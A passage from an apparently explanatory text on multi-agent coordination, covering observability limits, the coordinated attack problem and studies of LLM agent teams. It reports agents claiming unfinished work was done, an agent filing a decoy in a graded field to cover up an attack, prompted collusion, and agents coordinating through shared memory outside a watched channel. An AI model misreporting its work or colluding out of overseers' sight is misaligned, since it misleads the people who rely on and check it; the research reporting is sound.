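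A language model's draft is therefore a starting point for someone who knows the subject, who reviews it mainly for duplicates and missing details. The test questions are useful even without the draft. A depot could keep questions such as "Which crates may not travel with C1?" and "How much room is left in van A, in kilograms?", with the right answers for a sample of old records, and run them whenever anyone proposes to change a definition.

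## What a shared representation cannot supply

A depot's ontology can pass every test while the depot still sends out the wrong crate. Suppose rain has washed the labels off three identical crates, one of which holds solvent. A courier has come for the solvent and may not take anything else. The staff and their programs all use the same definition of "hazardous", but none of them can identify the crate to hand over.

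### Facts that nobody has observed

Heng proves exactly when a missing fact matters. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions when the world is in state *x*, and let Ω(*x*) be everything the team observes in that state. States that produce the same observation look alike to the team. The team can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation *y*,

```
the sets C(x), for all states x with Ω(x) = y,
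have at least one action in common.
```

To prove this, suppose the team has a procedure that always picks a valid action. The procedure uses only the observation, so it picks the same action in all states that produce the same observation. That action must be valid in each of them, so those states share a valid action. Conversely, if the states behind each observation share a valid action, the team can list one such action per observation and follow the list.

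When only C2's label was missing, one loading was safe either way, so the missing label did no harm. With the three unlabelled crates, each possible state allows a different handover, and no handover is valid in all three states. If the courier can wait while an inspector opens the crates, waiting is valid in every state.

If the courier won't wait, the team can pick at random. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be its chances of handing over each crate. The three states look alike, so these chances are the same whichever crate holds the solvent. They add up to at most 1, so at least one is a third or less. If the solvent is in that crate, the team succeeds at most a third of the time. Choosing each crate with equal probability guarantees a success rate of a third. By the same argument, the best guaranteed success rate is 1/*k* when *k* states look alike and no two of them share a valid action.

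The bound applies to the worst case. If old records show that this customer usually puts solvent in the left-hand crate, handing over that crate will succeed more than a third of the time, but it will fail whenever the customer puts the solvent elsewhere.

Discussion can't raise the guarantee. An agent's first message depends on what the agent has observed, and each later message depends on that and on earlier messages. The conversation would therefore run the same way in all states that the team's combined observations don't distinguish. But if one loader saw the solvent go into the middle crate, the combined observations single out one state, and one message is enough. A shared vocabulary helps the others understand that message, but it can't replace the loader's observation.

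New observations help, but only by a limited amount. An inspector who opens only the left-hand crate provides one yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no, two crates remain, so the guarantee rises only to one half. In general, *b* yes-or-no answers can raise it to at most 1/⌈*k*/2^*b*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

An ontology can also give different states the same description. The hub's ontology used the single term "hazardous" for both flammable and corrosive goods, so an inspector who knew which crate held acid would have had no term for recording that.

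Heng tested the theorem on a language model, gpt-6-sol. Each task contained a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed or reapplied changes to one shared setting, and the model had to name the version now in force. The last event was one of three operations, each of which left a different version in force. Heng prepared 40 tasks in two forms, one with the last event visible and one with it blanked out. With the last event blanked out, the text was the same whichever operation had occurred, so guessing would get about 13 of the 40 right.

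| What the model could do | Correct, last event visible | Correct, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reason with low, medium or high effort | 40, 40 and 40 of 40 | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| Work as a planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Take a majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Query a tool that could not show the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Query a tool that could show any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
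| Read one sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores between 12 and 17 was significantly above chance, as the theorem guarantees. The column of 40s is more useful because it shows that the model could do the task and lacked only the fact. When the event was hidden, the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, close to its real chance of being right.

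Heng reports a companion study with 80 new tasks, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both solved every task when told the current version. Without that information, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku 0 to 6, while guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. That assumption was wrong in every task, and it resembles the closed-world planner's assumption that an unlabelled crate is harmless.

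The pattern also appears in less artificial tasks. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that debated a question over several rounds. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Enlarging the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

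### Acting at the same moment

Agents may be unable to act together on a fact even when all of them know it. Suppose two robots must lift opposite ends of a long crate at the same moment, or it will tip. Robot 1 chooses ten o'clock and sends the time to Robot 2 over a network that sometimes loses messages.

Suppose robot 1 sends robot 2 a plan for lifting something together, over a link that can lose messages. If the message arrives, robot 2 knows the plan, but robot 1 doesn't know that it arrived and can't risk lifting alone. Robot 2 can send a receipt, but then it can't tell whether the receipt arrived, so it needs a receipt for the receipt. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one of these levels, so no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

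Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who can win only by attacking together and whose messengers may be captured. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). The proof that no procedure solves it goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure guarantees that either both robots lift or neither does, and that they never lift if no message gets through.
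2. Of all the ways events could unfold that end in a lift, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
3. Now suppose that the last of those messages had gone missing, along with anything sent after it. Its sender would have seen exactly the same things, so it would still lift.
4. Because the procedure guarantees agreement, the other robot would lift too.
5. The robots would then have lifted after one message fewer, which contradicts step 2.

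A procedure that meets both conditions in step 1 therefore never lifts the crate. Step 3 uses the same idea as Heng's theorem, since the sender acts the same way in two situations it can't tell apart.

Halpern and Moses prove more generally that simultaneous action requires common knowledge, which messages can't create if they might get lost or if their delivery time is uncertain.

A shared store doesn't remove the difficulty. Robot 1 can write `lift_at(C8, 10:00)` into the store, and every agent that looks finds the same fact. But robot 1 can't tell whether robot 2 has looked. If the store logs each read, robot 1 can check the log, but then robot 2 can't tell whether robot 1 has checked. Delayed reads behave like messages, so the proof applies to them unchanged. Two people at the same whiteboard do get common knowledge of what is on it, because each can see the other reading it.

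The problem arises when actions happen outside the store, as with lifts, telephone calls and changes to a partner's records. Changes inside the store avoid it because a commit makes either all its edits or none. The ontology can be common knowledge if engineers install the same version in every agent before work begins. But later changes to definitions reach the agents at different times, which is another reason for each record to include its ontology version.

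Practical systems use weaker kinds of agreement, several of which Halpern and Moses define. One requires all the agents to learn a fact within a fixed interval of each other, and another requires them all to learn it eventually. A third, for agents with clocks, requires each agent to know the fact when its own clock shows a certain time. Agents can reach these kinds of agreement when every message is sure to arrive within a suitable time. If messages can be lost for good, the same proof shows that agreement can't be guaranteed, even if the agents don't have to reach it simultaneously.

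Eventual agreement suits records. Suppose crate C1 passes from the depot's store to a partner's. A coordinating program asks both stores whether they can make the change, records the decision, and resends it until each store has applied it. One store may lag an hour behind the other, but they never reach opposite decisions. But Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take any length of time and one participant may crash, no deterministic procedure can both prevent disagreement and guarantee that the others reach a decision.

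The robots need a high probability of lifting within a short interval of each other. If their clocks agree to within a twentieth of a second and the crate can tolerate the resulting tilt, both can lift at a scheduled time. The remaining risk is that the plan never reaches robot 2. If the network loses one message in ten and the losses are independent, sending five copies would fail once in 100,000 attempts on average. Losses aren't independent when the whole network is down, so the depot should also limit the harm from a mismatch. For example, each robot could raise its end one centimetre and lower it again if its load sensor shows that the other end hasn't moved.

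### When talking lowers success

Messages can also leave a team worse informed than if it had sent none. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested two LLM agents in a simulated house, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Their tasks were household instructions, such as moving a toy pineapple and some toy food to a shelf. In some conditions the agents could message each other in English, either with or without using up a turn.

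The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The duplication rate is the share of joint decisions in which both agents chose the same action on the same object.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Duplication rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 0.529 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, agents encouraged to talk | 0.471 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
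| Messages free | 0.412 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Messages free, agents encouraged to talk | 0.392 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

Communication almost eliminated duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Making messages free didn't help, so the cost of sending them can't be the main explanation. Communication also lowered the success rate with Claude 3.5 Haiku (by 37 points) and Mistral Large (by 5 points).

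Dongre and Hakkani-Tür trace the loss to what the agents said. When sending a message used up a turn, the agents' messages contained 511 references to particular objects and places. Only 59 of these were to things the sender had seen and the partner had not, which is the information messages should pass on. Another 337 were to things neither agent had seen. Some of these may have been objects the agents still hoped to find, so the figure may overstate how often they made things up.

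In one task, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them all on a dining-room chair. One agent immediately reported that the kettle was in the entryway, although it had not found it. The other agent, which had also failed to find the kettle, confirmed that the step was complete. When the first agent then wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was, its partner replied that the kettle had already been moved. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, and ended by reporting that they were placing the kettle on the chair. No kettle appeared in the simulation. The agents met 83% of this task's conditions without messages and none with them.

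Both agents understood "kettle", "entryway" and "complete" the same way, so a better vocabulary would not have helped. A store that changes only through declared actions might have helped, because it would have contained no record of the move. At the depot, a message that C1 is in van A should likewise count as a claim until the door scanner confirms it.

Grounded messages did help in the study. In the pineapple task, one agent told the other exactly where it had put the pineapple, and the pair met every condition instead of a third of them. Across all the tasks in which sending a message used up a turn, messages lowered the overlap between the agents' beliefs by 0.15. Without the references to unseen things, they would have raised it by 0.19.

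The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably invent less. The sample may also be smaller than the 80 tasks Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report for the table. Most of the completion rates are impossible with 80 tasks, but all five are possible with 51.

Handling messages in a more structured way may avoid some of the damage. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, had agents translate what they saw and heard into symbolic beliefs. If Bob tells Alice that he found an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes the apple is there, not that she saw it there herself. Each agent also predicts what its partner will do and sends a message only when it expects a conflict or finds that one of them lacks something the other knows. Compared with the strongest earlier system, this cut communication by 64% to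 79% and made the agents 4% to 28% more efficient at completing tasks. The LLM agents in the comparison also exchanged messages, so the results favour structured messages over looser ones but do not show that structured messages work better than none.

### How often differing meanings are to blame

Pitre and colleagues' debates give a rough idea of how often agents fail because they mean different things. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. The researchers labelled each of these 3,211 runs with every kind of failure it contained, so the categories overlap.

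| Kind of failure | Debates | Share of the 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover from an error or disagreement | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Faulty consensus or final decision | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Failure to exchange or challenge reasoning | 456 | 14.2% |
| Agents interpreting the task or its terms differently | 98 | 3.1% |

The last row is part of the row above it and makes up about a fifth of its cases. Two other labels also concern meaning: 351 debates included a misreading of the question, and 55 treated different answers as equivalent. Together, these three problems would account for at most 16% of the failures, even if no debate had more than one of them. Differences of interpretation were also among the easier errors to correct.

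Agreement on a wrong interpretation did far more damage. In 62% of the failed debates, the group shared a flawed framing and kept to it after someone had raised a correction or an alternative.

These figures depend on labels assigned by a language model. The labels matched human judgements well overall, with an F-measure of 0.84 on the finer categories, but there could still be sizeable errors in a category with 98 members. Every agent in the debates also received the same question in English, which left little scope for clashing vocabularies.

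In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents working for different people or firms, each with its own files, tools and private instructions. From more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, they derived 20 kinds of failure, none of which is a disagreement about what a term means. The closest are passing on a job with its limits changed, such as a dropped price ceiling, and filing records that don't match the other party's.

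Many failures involved information that the team had but didn't use. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided" when a colleague it never contacted had the file. Another said it had no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could fetch pages by other means. The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. They warn that the study shows which failures occur but doesn't reliably show how often.

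Neither study set out to test agents with separate ontologies. Differences in meaning are probably more frequent when a vocabulary is large and makes fine distinctions, as the disagreements among people coding with SNOMED CT suggest. Missing facts and unchecked claims look like a greater danger than differences in meaning for agents that all use the depot's dozen terms. Both problems could matter for the depot and its partner firm.

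### Gains that may be noise

Small improvements from coordination are hard to distinguish from chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways for agents to share a record of failed actions. One put a summary of earlier failures into the agent's instructions. The other warned an agent whenever it repeated an action that had failed before. A control group shared nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 customer-service tasks twice under each arrangement, so that second attempts could draw on failures from the first.

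All three arrangements succeeded in 54% of second attempts. On first attempts, one channel scored 18 points above the other, a statistically significant gap, even though the record was still empty and neither channel could make any difference. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment, the gap was 3 points in the other direction. With both runs pooled, no difference was significant, and the data were compatible with gaps of up to about 15 points.

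The study had too few tasks to show that the channels are useless. Only 8 to 17 tasks could distinguish the arrangements in the most important comparison, which covered second attempts at tasks that had failed the first time. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,000 tasks, even with each task tried under both arrangements, and this part of the benchmark has 114. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list ten published gains from coordination, seven of them under 12 points, but caution that those experiments used other models and tasks, where the noise may be smaller. The noise was close to zero in their own small test on airline tasks.

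The 18-point drop in the dialogue study is as large as the gap that vanished here, so its exact size is uncertain. The drop itself is more certain, because success fell in all four talking conditions and with all three models. OntoPlan's lead over its rivals, 0.89 against 0.27, is far too large to be noise of this kind.

A fair test also has to give a single agent the same information as the team. Heng reanalysed published runs of TeamBench and found that removing the planner or the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. But the team's pass rate was 36.0%, compared with 31.1% for a single agent that received the full specification, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team helped mainly when the specification was split among its members.

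### Misleading in correct terms

Agents that share every definition may still have different goals. Suppose the depot charges 40 euros extra for a hazardous crate, and a customer's agent records a crate of batteries as `OrdinaryCrate`. The false record misleads the planner because both sides understand the term in the same way. If nothing else in the store describes the contents, the record breaks no rule, and the customer's agent keeps its ontological commitment.

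Shekkizhar and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulated security incidents. An agent privately instructed to cover up an attack received proof of which machine the attacker had used, but filed a decoy. In some filings, the agent named the true machine in its written account but entered the decoy in the field that the graders scored.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much information a sender can convey to a receiver who wants something different. Suppose the ontology has a relation for urgency, with values from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. The dispatcher wants to give each crate the priority it deserves, and each customer wants a priority 0.1 higher. If the dispatcher believed the reports, customers would add 0.1 to them. The dispatcher would learn to subtract 0.1, and customers would add more.

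If all levels of urgency are equally likely, customers can report any urgency without penalty and the dispatcher can't check, the most informative stable outcome has only two messages. Customers whose urgency is below 0.3 send one, and the dispatcher gives them priority 0.15. The rest send the other and get 0.65. A customer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from the two priorities, so nobody gains by switching. However fine the ontology's urgency scale is, the dispatcher learns only whether urgency is low or high. If customers wanted 0.25 more priority than they deserved, their messages would convey nothing.

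Better definitions can't stop customers from lying about what is in a crate, but checks and penalties can. If inspectors open one crate in ten and a lie saves the customer 40 euros, the fine has to exceed 400 euros to make lying unprofitable. Imposing the fine also requires knowing who made the claim, which the stored source of each label shows.

Agents may also cooperate against the firm that runs the system. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, some models colluded as buyers in almost every market when their prompts suggested it, while others always refused. None colluded unprompted. Watching the message channel is not enough to catch such cooperation, because agents can also coordinate through shared memory. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found that agents whose instructions mentioned no other agents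 still used each other's results from a store that each took to be its own. A team should therefore treat any shared store as a channel, separate the agents' areas within it and log what they read and write.
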